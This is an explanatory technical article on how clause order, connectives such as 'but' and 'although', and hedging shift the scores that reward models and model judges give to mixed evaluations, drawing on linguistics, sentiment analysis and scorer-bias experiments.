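# How clause order and hedging affect the scores that reward models and model judges give to mixed evaluations

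## How reward models and model judges turn a text into a score

Reward models and model judges grade text automatically. Developers use them to compare and train language models, since people cannot grade every response by hand. A reward model is a language model adapted to return a single number for a prompt and a response. A model judge is a language model given written instructions to grade one response or choose between several. "Scorer" here means either one.

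Many of the responses that scorers grade contain a mixed evaluation, a text that states both merits and faults of the same thing. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to check a proof. The chatbot might answer in any of these ways:

- The proof is elegant, but step three fails.
- Step three fails, but the proof is elegant.
- Although the proof is elegant, step three fails.
- The proof is elegant, but I'm not sure step three works.
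- The proof is elegant, but step three needs a citation.

Of these differences, the one about the citation should clearly change the score, because a failed step invalidates a proof and a missing citation does not. The hedged version ("I'm not sure") is harder to judge, since its value depends on whether step three really fails. For such cases, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) says that a scorer competent at the task should rank a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong answer. Swapping the clauses around "but" keeps both facts and changes the emphasis, which may matter to a student deciding whether to start again. Replacing "but" with "although" in the third version keeps the failure as the main point, so there seems to be little reason for the score to change much.

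*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgment errors from judgment biases. A judgment error occurs when a scorer misjudges the quality of a response because it lacks knowledge or reasoning, for instance by rewarding "step three fails" when step three is sound. A judgment bias occurs when a feature irrelevant to the task systematically shifts the score while the quality stays fixed. The distinction works well for bold type or padding but less well for mixed evaluations, because someone must first decide whether clause order or a hedge is part of the response's quality or only its presentation, and the answer varies from case to case.

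### From preference pairs to a number

Training a reward model begins with preference pairs. An annotator, human or model, compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Some annotators also record how much better, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the common practice is to reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". These labels don't record reasons, such as praise that came too early or criticism that was too soft. A reward model therefore has to learn any weighting of faults against merits from many labels that don't explain the choice.

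The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these verdicts to scores. It gives every response a positive strength p and sets the chance that response y1 beats response y2 at p1 / (p1 + p2). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, divide top and bottom by e^r(y1), and the formula becomes

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

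The sigmoid function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. When the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, about 0.693, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The loss falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's, and it is about 1.31 when the rejected response scores one point higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

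Suppose a reward model gives 1.8 to "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" and 1.3 to the version with the clauses swapped. The gap of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%, that an annotator would choose the original order. A gap of 0.1 would correspond to 52%, and a gap of 2 to 88%.

The score of 1.8 has no meaning by itself. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and a positive score does not mean that a response is good. A gap of 0.5 from one reward model is also not directly comparable to a gap of 0.5 from another whose scores spread more widely. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested reordered versions of a Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction on five reward models. To account for the differences in spread, they divided each gap by the standard deviation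 of that model's scores for the original texts.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the limits of the Bradley–Terry model that it has no place for ties and that it reduces every dimension of quality to one number. Two wordings that a careful reader would call equally good will nearly always get slightly different scores. A score difference between two clause orders is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of a fault in the scorer. The evidence is stronger if the difference goes in the same direction across many minimal pairs (texts that differ only in the feature under test) and is large compared with the difference between the same reward model's scores for a true criticism and a false one.

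### Reading the score at the last token

The number itself comes from one place in the text. A language model processes a response as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers called a hidden state at each position. In the usual reward model only the hidden state at the last token counts. A small output layer, the reward head, multiplies that list by learned weights and adds up the result:

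r(x, y) = W · h(last token),

with x for the prompt, y for the response and W for the weights. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls the hidden state at this position, once training is over, a "preference representation". The design holds across a wide range of sizes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model with a linear layer on top, while the experiment in *OR Else* used a frozen one-billion-parameter model and trained only a small head on 8,000 pairs. That second model also cut every prompt and response to 512 tokens in all, so a criticism that came after the cut could not affect the score.

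These models compute the score at the last token because they use causal attention, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. At the word "elegant" in "The proof is elegant, but step three fails", the hidden state cannot reflect the failure. Only the final position has access to the entire response, so any praise, fault, hedge or connective that affects the score has to reach the reward head through the final hidden state. The hidden states are also sensitive to order, so the architecture does not guarantee that two arrangements of the same clauses will get the same score. Which clause weighs more depends on training.

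Subtracting a standard reward model's output at the comma from its final score does not reliably show how much the criticism after the comma lowered the score, because these models' intermediate outputs are not dependable partial scores. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven reward models with the ordinary loss and checked how often each ranked a pair of responses correctly. They were right 84% to 94% of the time at the final token, but only 48% to 60% of the time halfway through the responses, where guessing would give 50%. The smaller amount of evidence in half a response does not explain the drop, because accuracy at the halfway point rose to 88.9% in the largest model when Nikulkov added a training term that pushed the intermediate outputs towards the final score. The information was already available at that point, but the standard loss does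 not train the model to express it as a score before the end.

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) argues that reading the score at the end of a text tends to favour what comes last. Zang trained a reward model on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, divided each prompt and response into ten equal stretches, and masked them one after another from the front. Accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the text was masked, then fell sharply. In the pairs that the model misjudged, attention also jumped abruptly in the late stretches. These results are suggestive, but the masking removed the prompt first, and the end of a reply may simply contain enough to identify the better one. They also concern whole conversations, so a preference for the last fifth of a dialogue may not extend to two clauses eight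 words apart.

A comparison by Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *You Only Judge Once* also counts against blaming the readout position alone. They built a reward model for text, images and video, and tried several ways of summarising a response. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was almost the same for reading the last token (64.8%) as for averaging the hidden states of all the tokens (64.6%), though these figures don't measure sensitivity to order.

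### Judges that compare, grade or apply a rubric

A model judge receives instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and writes out a verdict, so it needs no reward head. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a function from a query and one response to a real number, and a judge used for direct comparison as a function from a query and two responses to a choice. To compare two wordings, an experimenter can score each separately with a reward model and subtract one score from the other, or put both in one prompt for a pairwise judge, which outputs its choice directly.

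Under the standard pairwise instructions, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge must compare two answers, explain briefly, and finish with a verdict for one answer or a tie, ignoring the order in which the answers appear. The order may still affect the verdict, so careful experimenters run every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. Peng and colleagues did this and converted the verdicts to a scale on which 1 means a clear preference for the original wording, 0 a clear preference for the edited wording, and 0.5 a tie. Swapping the answers guards against position bias, a change in score caused by where a response appears in the prompt, but it doesn't change the order of clauses inside each answer.

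Judges can also grade one response alone, say from 1 to 5. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that such grading is more sensitive than open-ended comparison to missing steps and fine decisions about partial credit, and a mixed evaluation of a proof depends largely on partial credit. Single grades are also noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, and at least one rating in five differed from the score the same judge gave most often to the same response. On the five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the better response of a pair a strictly higher grade only 50.1% of the time. A study that grades each wording once could easily mistake this noise for a clause-order effect, or miss a real effect because both wordings got a 4.

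Rubrics break the judgment into parts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion True or False, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria marked True divided by the total of the positive weights. For the student's proof, a rubric might give 5 points for identifying the failed step, 3 for suggesting a repair and 2 for acknowledging what works. "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" earns 7 of 10 points, or 0.7, in either clause order, provided the judge applies the criteria literally. Order and hedging can still affect the score if the rubric includes a criterion such as "makes clear that the proof is invalid", because that verdict depends on how strongly the sentence puts the point.

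Zhang and colleagues compared True/False verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 and found that the ratings produced fewer tied rewards. Models trained on the ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the ratings were not consistently more accurate. A finer scale separates responses that would tie on a coarse one, whether they differ in substance or in wording.

Comparing answers can produce quite different results from scoring them with a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality and had practising attorneys assess them both ways. Comparison recovered the intended order far better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for rubrics, and model graders showed the same pattern. Rank correlation is a coarse measure with only three levels per task, and the advantage was smaller when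 counted by individual judgment, at 0.669 against 0.542. Still, a result about mixed evaluations under one format needs testing before it is applied to the other.

### How the scores enter training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores guide the training of another model, called the policy. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the original model. Judges can also supply the reward. Zhang and colleagues had the policy write eight responses to each question and reinforced those that the rubric judge scored above the rest of the group. With either source of reward, if one wording consistently scores higher than another, the policy can learn to use it more often.

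### Quality and favourability

Research on scoring mixed texts often conflates judging the quality of a response that contains a mixed evaluation with judging how favourable a mixed text is towards what it evaluates. For example, if step three of a student's proof really fails, a scorer can be right to give "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" a high score for quality as an answer to the student and a low score for favourability towards the proof.

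*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports that language models' labels matched human labels on 92% to 95% of film-review snippets, and that most disagreements involved snippets with both positive and negative elements. The human annotator labeled "light, cute and forgettable" positive, while two models labeled it negative. The stated reason from one of them, GLM-5.1, was that the "conclusive term" outweighed the slight praise. The position of "forgettable" may have decided the label, as "conclusive" suggests, but so may its strength, since it is also the strongest of the three words. Separating the two explanations would require testing "forgettable, light and cute".

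*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on a harder version of the task. The model had to infer, from baseball fans' written comments alone, the 0-to-10 rating each fan had given the day out. Two-thirds of its estimates fell within one point of the true rating. The estimates were about one point too low on average, and 1.64 points too low for fans who had given a 7 or 8, many of whom were happy but wrote about what went wrong. The company researchers who ran the study attribute the gap mainly to the difference between an overall verdict and the incidents people choose to write about, and they concede that models' tendency to avoid the ends of a scale may contribute. The study did not vary clause order, and neither explanation involves it.

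An order effect means something different when a judge scores how favourable an evaluation is than when it scores how good the evaluation is. If "Step three fails, but the proof is elegant" reads as kinder to the proof than the reverse order, a higher favourability score for that order may be accurate, because the emphasis has moved. A change in the quality score is justified only if the new order serves the student better or worse. Problems arise when one kind of score is used in place of the other. Zhou and colleagues include in their list of biases a sentiment bias, in which the emotional tone of a response changes the verdict when its correctness should decide. A judge with that bias would give the kinder wording a higher quality score even where the student most needed to hear that the proof was broken.

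## What clause order and connectives properly change

Swapping two clauses can change what a speaker is arguing for, so giving the two versions different scores is not necessarily a mistake. The effect depends largely on the connective. "The proof is elegant and the notation is clean" means nearly the same thing in either order, but swapping the clauses on either side of a "but" can change the speaker's overall point.

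### How "but" gives a sentence its direction

The linguists Jean-Claude Anscombre and Oswald Ducrot explained "but" by treating sentences as arguments for conclusions, which speakers often leave unstated. In *Slovenian Lectures*, Ducrot imagines someone who answers an invitation to go for a walk with "The weather's beautiful but I'm tired." Everyone would understand this as a refusal, because the speaker presents the good weather as a reason to go and the tiredness as a stronger reason not to. The same words sound wrong after "All right, let's go" and natural after "No, let's not." A speaker who says "P but Q" presents P and Q as supporting opposite conclusions and gives Q more weight.

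Reversing the clauses therefore reverses the argument. Ouertani (2013), in *Implicit Sensitive Text Summarization based on Data Conveyed by Connectives*, compares "The weather is beautiful but I have to work", which argues against going out, with the same clauses in the opposite order, which argues for it. The link between weather and going out is what Anscombre and Ducrot call a topos, a rule of thumb that speaker and hearer share and that comes in degrees. Here, the better the weather, the more reason there is to go out. Ouertani also compared the two sentences using latent semantic analysis, an older technique that ignores word order and skips words such as "but", and got a similarity of 1.0, the maximum. A scorer built that way would be perfectly consistent across clause orders but would miss the reversal of the argument.

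The same thing happens when a student asks, "Can I hand this in?" The reply "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" means no, while "Step three fails, but the proof is elegant" suggests that the elegance might make up for the failure. The proof is the same in both cases, and Ducrot cautions that an utterance can point toward a conclusion without making that conclusion acceptable.

"But" can even determine whether a remark counts as praise. In "The proof is short, but it skips a step", shortness is a merit. In "The proof is short, but it is complete", it has become a possible drawback. Ducrot describes the function of "but" as bringing out the "argumentative potential" of the segments it joins, and gives the example "Peter doesn't know all wines but he does know some", where "but" turns a plain limitation into a criticism of Peter's knowledge. An experimenter who replaces "but" with "and"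 or a full stop may therefore change how readers take the first clause as well as how much weight they give the second. (The "but" in "not X, but Y" works differently again, because the speaker rejects X instead of granting it.)

A writer who uses "although" can put the main point first or last, because "Although P, Q" and "Q, although P" both make Q the main clause and P the concession. With "but", the main point always comes second.

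### How far people follow the connective

In *'But' Implicatures*, Janssens and Schaeken (2016) tested whether people give Q more weight, and whether "but" or the final position is responsible. They analysed answers from 204 Dutch-speaking students who read short stories about someone facing a decision. In one story, a mother wonders whether to buy her daughter a teddy bear and thinks, "Ella has been bad, but she lost her teddy bear." Other versions had a full stop in place of "but". The students chose the conclusion the mother would draw.

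When the conclusion began with "so", students chose the conclusion that Q supported 64% of the time if "but" joined P and Q, and 56% of the time if a full stop separated them. Q's final position alone had little effect, and "but" added eight percentage points. The strength of the arguments mattered far more. Averaged over both versions, students chose Q's conclusion 82% of the time when a strong Q followed a weak P, but only 35% of the time when a weak Q followed a strong P. Janssens and Schaeken conclude that readers often override the usual reading of "but" when one argument is clearly better.

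A failed step is about the strongest argument there could be against a proof, so many readers of "Step three fails, but the proof is elegant" would presumably still conclude that the proof is no good. The experiment used everyday decisions and a forced choice between two conclusions, so its percentages don't apply directly to scores. But they suggest that a scorer whose verdict on the proof flips with the clause order is more affected by "but" than people are.

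### When an order effect counts as an error

Before calling an order effect an error, an experimenter needs to decide how emphasis should affect the score. A favourability score can rightly follow the emphasis, but whether a quality score should rise or fall depends on the question the response answers. If the student asked whether the proof is valid, the versions that emphasise the failure are better answers. If the student already knew about step three and asked whether the approach was worth saving, the versions that emphasise the elegance may be better.

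A scorer is then wrong if its score moves in the wrong direction when the emphasis changes. It is also wrong if its score moves noticeably when the emphasis is the same, as in "Although the proof is elegant, step three fails" and "Step three fails, although the proof is elegant." Even a shift in the right direction is too large if it is about as big as the score difference between a true criticism and a false one.

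Order can matter in a long review, where a reader who stops early sees only the first few points. This is a good reason to put a serious fault near the top. It has little force within an eight-word sentence, so it seems fair to treat an effect of position alone there as a flaw in the scorer.

### The "A-but-B" rule in sentiment analysis

Researchers in sentiment analysis, the automatic labelling of text as positive or negative, turned the extra weight of the second clause into a rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016) applied this rule to a neural classifier.

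Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics*, used a version of the rule that can adjust a finished classifier's predictions. Let p(t) be the probability that the classifier gives to label t for the whole sentence, and v(t) the probability that it gives to the same label for clause B alone. The adjusted probability is proportional to

p(t) · exp(−C · (1 − v(t))),

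where C sets the strength of the rule. Chen and colleagues used C = 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" a 60% chance of being positive and gives "step three fails" alone a 10% chance. The positive label then gets 0.6 · e^(−4.5), or about 0.007, and the negative label gets 0.4 · e^(−0.5), or about 0.243. After rescaling so that the two add up to one, the chance of a positive label has dropped from 60% to under 3%.

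*Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis* (Vilares, Gómez-Rodríguez and Alonso, 2016) uses a less strict rule, which reduces the sentiment value of the part before "but" by 25% and then adds up the values for the whole sentence. If "elegant" is worth +3 and "fails" −3 (again invented values), the original order gets 0.75 × 3 − 3 = −0.75 and the swapped order gets +0.75. The strict rule would give them −3 and +3, and without any rule both would get 0. Researchers who agree on the direction of the effect can therefore still disagree a great deal about its size.

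The rule also has limits. In *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020), the two classifiers that used it did worse than a plain network on one of three datasets, and the researchers concluded that the rule does not always generalise. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (2018) found smaller gains from the rule than earlier work had reported, and found that classifiers made most of their errors on sentences whose sentiment people found ambiguous. Where people disagree about whether a mixed sentence is positive, a score that departs from the rule is weak evidence of a mistake.

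Some systems have applied the rule to the wrong connective. *A Hybrid Persian Sentiment Analysis Framework* (2019) groups "although" with "but" and takes the overall sentiment from the second part of the sentence. In English, this works for "Although step three fails, the proof is elegant", where the main clause comes second, but not for "The proof is elegant, although step three fails", where the concession comes second. The mistake is easy to make because the emphasized part of a sentence with "but" always comes second.

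### What language models pick up without a rule

Language models learn something like the rule from ordinary text. Gagne and Dayan (2023), in *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, ran GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on two million sentences from Reddit. They trained small predictors to estimate, from the hidden state at each word, how positive the sentence would be by the end. The prediction often reversed at the word "but", before the model processed any of the second clause. The connective alone can therefore change the information in a hidden state. Reward models also compute their scores from a hidden state, but Gagne and Dayan did not test reward models.

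In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) looked at which words a classifier relies on. Their method splits a prediction into contributions from groups of words, then searches for the logical formula that best matches those contributions, such as "'delightfully' is present and 'strange it is' is absent". They applied it to BERT, a language model they used as a sentiment classifier, and to 36 film-review sentences of the form "A but B". Most of the best formulas required words from B to be present and words from A to be absent. To check this, they deleted everything up to and including "but" from 410 sentences and classified what was left. Accuracy fell only from 84.63% to 84.39%.

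That difference is one sentence out of 410, so the first clause added almost nothing to accuracy. The classifier may still have labelled more than one sentence differently, since errors in one direction can cancel errors in the other. The result is limited as evidence about scorers for two reasons. Schnake and colleagues had chosen the 36 sentences so that B matched the correct label and A had the opposite sentiment, which made ignoring A look sensible. B was also both the last clause and the emphasised one in every sentence, so the classifier may have learned to rely on "but", on the end of the sentence, or on both.

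Ignoring the first clause also does more harm when judging quality than when classifying sentiment. A sentiment classifier can often ignore "step three fails" in "Step three fails, but the proof is elegant" and still predict the right label, because the label usually matches the second clause. A scorer that ignored the same clause would grade the reply as if it contained no criticism.

### Primacy in human judgments

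The "A-but-B" rule favours what comes last, but an experiment on people found an advantage for what comes first. Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read 34 people a description of someone as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another 24 people heard the same six words in reverse order. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second pictured someone whose serious problems got in the way of their abilities.

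Asch then read both lists to a new group of 24, starting with the one that put the unfavourable traits first. Fourteen said their impression changed when they heard the second list, and ten said it did not. Some of those ten had waited for the whole list before forming a view. Everyone heard the lists in the same sequence, so hearing the traits a second time may have caused part of the change.

Asch thought that the first traits set a direction and people fit the later ones to it, so that "impulsive" suggests energy in one list and instability in the other. On this account, position alone does not explain the result. This is close to Ducrot's idea that the direction of an argument changes the value of the words in it. The effect was less clear when the unfavourable trait came abruptly. When "evasive" followed six mostly favourable traits, some listeners treated it as secondary, while others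 said that it overturned their whole impression. "Step three fails", coming straight after "The proof is elegant", could have either effect.

The trait lists had no connectives, so listeners could not tell from the grammar which trait mattered most. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) also tested commercial chatbots for a primacy effect in bare lists. In "The proof is elegant, but step three fails", primacy would give more weight to the elegance, while "but" emphasises the failure. A primacy effect in bare lists therefore does not show how a scorer will treat a concession.

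### Four sentences that separate position from emphasis

Swapping the clauses around "but" changes position and emphasis at once. An experimenter can add two sentences with "although" to measure the two effects separately. The scores in the table are invented, and each represents how well a sentence answers a student who has asked whether the proof is valid.

| | Sentence | Last clause | Main point | Scorer A | Scorer B |
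|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | The proof is elegant, but step three fails | fault | fault | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| b | Step three fails, but the proof is elegant | praise | praise | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| c | The proof is elegant, although step three fails | fault | praise | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| d | Step three fails, although the proof is elegant | praise | fault | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Swapping the clauses around "but" gives a gap of 0.5 for both scorers, so that test alone could not tell them apart. The full set can. The effect of position is the average score with the fault last minus the average with the praise last:

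position = (a + c)/2 − (b + d)/2.

For scorer A this is 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, and for scorer B it is 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5. The effect of emphasis is the average with the fault as the main point minus the average with the praise as the main point:

emphasis = (a + d)/2 − (b + c)/2.

This comes to 1.65 − 1.25 = 0.4 for scorer A and zero for scorer B. Scorer A mostly gives higher scores to replies that make the failure their main point, which is reasonable given the student's question. Scorer B gives higher scores to replies that end with the fault, regardless of their main point.

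The two effects also explain the original gap. With "but" they add up, so the gap for scorer A is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. With "although" they oppose each other, so c − d is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. If a scorer's preference between clause orders reverses when "although" replaces "but", emphasis has the larger effect.

The four sentences leave one question open. The effect of emphasis might itself depend on position, which statisticians call an interaction. For scorer A, making the fault the main point adds 0.6 when the fault comes last (a − c) and only 0.2 when the praise comes last (d − b). The usual measure of the interaction is half the difference between these, or 0.2. But the formula can be rearranged:

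½[(a − c) − (d − b)] = (a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2.

The right-hand side equals the average score of the "but" sentences minus the average score of the "although" sentences, because the main point comes last in both "but" sentences and first in both "although" sentences. Scorer A may give emphasis more weight when the fault comes last, or it may score "but" higher than "although", and the four sentences are not enough to tell which.

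Moving "although" to the front solves the problem, because it provides sentences in which the main point comes last without using "but":

- (e) Although the proof is elegant, step three fails.
- (f) Although step three fails, the proof is elegant.

Sentences c, d, e and f now cover every combination of position and emphasis with a single connective. Suppose scorer A gives e a score of 1.6 and f a score of 1.1. When e and f replace a and b, the effect of position is still 0.1 and the effect of emphasis is still 0.4, but the interaction is (1.6 + 1.1)/2 − (1.2 + 1.5)/2 = 0. The earlier interaction of 0.2 therefore came from scorer A giving higher scores to sentences with the word "but", since a scores 0.2 higher than e and b scores 0.2 higher than f. If e and f had scored 1.8 and 1.3, the same as a and b, the interaction would have stayed at 0.2 and the choice of word would have made no difference.

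The design assumes that readers take the main clause as the main point. This is least certain for sentence c, "The proof is elegant, although step three fails", which can come across as praise followed by a serious second thought. An experimenter could check this with Janssens and Schaeken's method, by showing people each sentence and asking what the writer would conclude about the proof. If most people conclude from c that the proof is invalid, its label in the table is wrong for this test.

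Tests also need to vary the content of the clauses. In Janssens and Schaeken's experiment, when both arguments were strong, students followed the second one 74% of the time if it was negative and 50% of the time if it was positive. When both were weak, the pattern reversed, at 51% and 70%. A result based only on an elegant proof with a failed step could therefore be specific to that pairing. Testing many pairs, with both mild and serious faults, would show whether position and emphasis have consistent effects.

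## Experiments that move a clause or sentence within a text

No published experiment appears to have swapped the clauses of mixed evaluations with "but" or "although", such as "The proof is elegant, but step three fails", and compared the scores that reward models or model judges gave to the two orders. Researchers have reordered a different kind of contrast, moved an altered sentence through a document and rearranged lists of traits, and in each case order changed some of the scores. These results don't show whether scorers respond to the emphasis of a concession, to position, or to both.

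Earlier studies examined whether scorers ignored order. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports that shuffling the sentences of student essays changed the scores of three automatic graders by only 10%, 2% and 3%, even though shuffling damages an essay's argument. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that reward models for summaries were sensitive to shuffled sentences, while ROUGE, a metric based on word overlap, largely was not. Shuffling makes a text worse, so a scorer should respond to it. A test for bias has to change the order while keeping the text equally good.

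### Reordering a correction

Peng and colleagues came closest to this kind of experiment, using the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). They selected about 300 answers in which commercial models had used it, then made a reordered version and a shortened version of each. In an English equivalent, feedback on a proof might say "The gap is not in the algebra, but in step three." The reordered version would be "The gap is in step three, not in the algebra", and the shortened version would be "The gap is in step three". Five reward models scored the full answers, and two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared the versions in pairs.

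Peng and colleagues also labelled each correction by whether the context called for it. For example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is needed if someone has just reported that a faster CPU did not help. It is optional if no one has suggested the CPU as a possible cause, which they call an unlicensed use, or if the answer has already ruled the CPU out. Of 307 corrections, 141 were needed, 162 were optional and four were defective. The labels are approximate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced them and people reviewed them. Two trained annotators who independently labelled 100 cases agreed on 77.

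Among the optional corrections, three reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) gave the original order the higher score in 68.3% to 76.8% of the pairs that did not tie. ArmoRM had a weaker preference for the original, and InternLM2 preferred the reordered version.

To check whether the original order made the answers better, Peng and colleagues had another language model rate the versions on up to 24 dimensions of general quality. They kept only the pairs with identical ratings on every dimension that applied. These pairs include both needed and optional corrections.

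| Reward model | Original scored higher | Reordered scored higher | Tied | Original's share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36 | 10 | 11 | 78.3% |
| Skywork | 30 | 11 | 26 | 73.2% |
| OffsetBias | 38 | 14 | 5 | 73.1% |
| ArmoRM | 24 | 20 | 13 | 54.5% |
| InternLM2 | 16 | 28 | 23 | 36.4% |

The preference persisted in the same three models, though the samples are small and leaving out ties makes it look stronger. Skywork tied on 26 of 67 pairs, and if each tie counts as half a win, its preference for the original falls from 73% to 64%. ArmoRM's result is close to an even split. A model with no preference would produce a split as uneven as InternLM2's about one time in ten, so the reversal is less certain than the other three results. Win rates also don't measure the size of the differences, so a reward model that always scored the original 0.01 points higher would have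 a win rate of 100%.

Another weakness of the design is that the reordered sentences may fit their surroundings less well. In every pair, a model had written "not X, but Y" as part of its answer, and the reordered version was a later edit. Peng and colleagues did not run the reverse test, starting from answers that already contained "Y, not X". The results for OffsetBias are consistent with a poorer fit. It preferred the original to the reordered version by 38 to 14, but preferred the original to the shortened version by only 29 to 26. If it simply favoured the phrase "not X, but Y", the margin over the shortened version should have been larger. FsfairX, however, preferred the original by a wide margin in both comparisons, with 39 to 18 against the shortened version.

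The judges' preferences were smaller. On unlicensed corrections, the original order got an average of 0.563 from Claude and 0.517 from GPT, where 0.5 is a tie and 0.75 is a slight preference for the original. A judge that slightly preferred the original in a quarter of its verdicts and called the rest ties would average about the same as Claude. To match GPT's average, it would slightly prefer the original in about 7% of verdicts.

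Whether the correction was needed made almost no difference. Claude's average for the original order was 0.567 when the context called for the correction and 0.563 when it did not, and GPT's two averages differed by 0.001. Across the reward models, the preference for the original order was only 0.002 standard deviations larger for needed corrections than for optional ones, and the margin of error included zero. If the scorers preferred the original order because a reader might want to see a live misconception rejected first, their preference should have been stronger when there was a misconception to reject.

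One example came from a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title. It included a sentence saying that the title was about more than winning, although nobody had said otherwise. A judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it to the reordered version because it "reads smoothly and passionately". That may be a fair reason to prefer a piece of sports commentary, but it would be a poor way to choose between versions of "The gap is not in the algebra, but in step three", where the student needs to know which step to fix.

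These findings do not carry over directly to mixed evaluations, because "not X, but Y" is a correction, while "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" contains a concession. Someone who makes a correction asserts only Y, in either order, but swapping the clauses of a concession around "but" changes the main point. Peng and colleagues therefore kept the main claim fixed when they changed the order, so their test is more like comparing "Although the proof is elegant, step three fails" with "Step three fails, although the proof is elegant". The match is still loose, because their edit also replaced one set phrase with another. They tested Mandarin phrases, not the English equivalents.

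In English, there is evidence that reward models favour a related kind of contrast, but not that they favour a particular order. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used four reward models from the Skywork family to score sentences containing "rather than" from research papers. They compared each sentence with two altered versions, one without the "rather than" clause and one that replaced it with a clause of similar length that made no contrast. The reward models favoured the sentences with "rather than". Peng and colleagues used one of the same four models, so its preference for keeping a rejected alternative is not limited to Mandarin. Zamaraeva and colleagues did not move the clause, so their experiment cannot show whether its position matters.

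### Moving an altered sentence through a document

Position could matter more in a long review than in a single sentence. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, tested the effect of position in documents of up to 19 sentences. They took a sentence from the middle of a Wikipedia article and altered it by inserting "not", swapping "and" and "or", or replacing a name. They put zero to nine sentences before it and zero to nine after it. Seven language models then rated how similar the altered document was to the unaltered one, from 0 to 100. A lower rating means the model treated the alteration as more serious.

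To measure the effect of position, Aksoy and colleagues subtracted the average rating when the altered sentence was in the first half of the document from the average when it was in the second half. The difference reached 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Gemma 4, so both penalised early changes more than late ones. For the other five models it was about one point or less.

The severity of an alteration affected Gemma's and GPT-4o's average ratings more than its position did. Gemma's average rating was 15 points lower for an inserted "not" than for a swapped "and" or "or", and moving the negation changed its rating by up to two-fifths of that gap. For GPT-4o the gap was 37 points, and the effect of position was about a seventh of that. These position effects come from comparing the halves of a document, which averages out the extremes. Aksoy and colleagues compared documents of the same length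 that either began or ended with the negated sentence, and GPT-4o's ratings differed by as much as 16.5 points. Those of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol differed by less than three points, wherever the sentence was.

However, the surrounding text changed along with the position. A sentence at the start of one of these documents had only the sentences that originally followed it, and a sentence at the end had only those that originally preceded it. Later sentences often build on earlier ones, so a false statement at the start may contradict more of the text. Aksoy and colleagues also ran the test with surrounding sentences from an unrelated article, which removes most such contradictions. Gemma's penalty for early changes shrank, as did GPT-4o's penalty for early negations. For the other two alterations, GPT-4o now penalised late changes more. At least part of the apparent effect of position therefore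 depends on the surrounding text.

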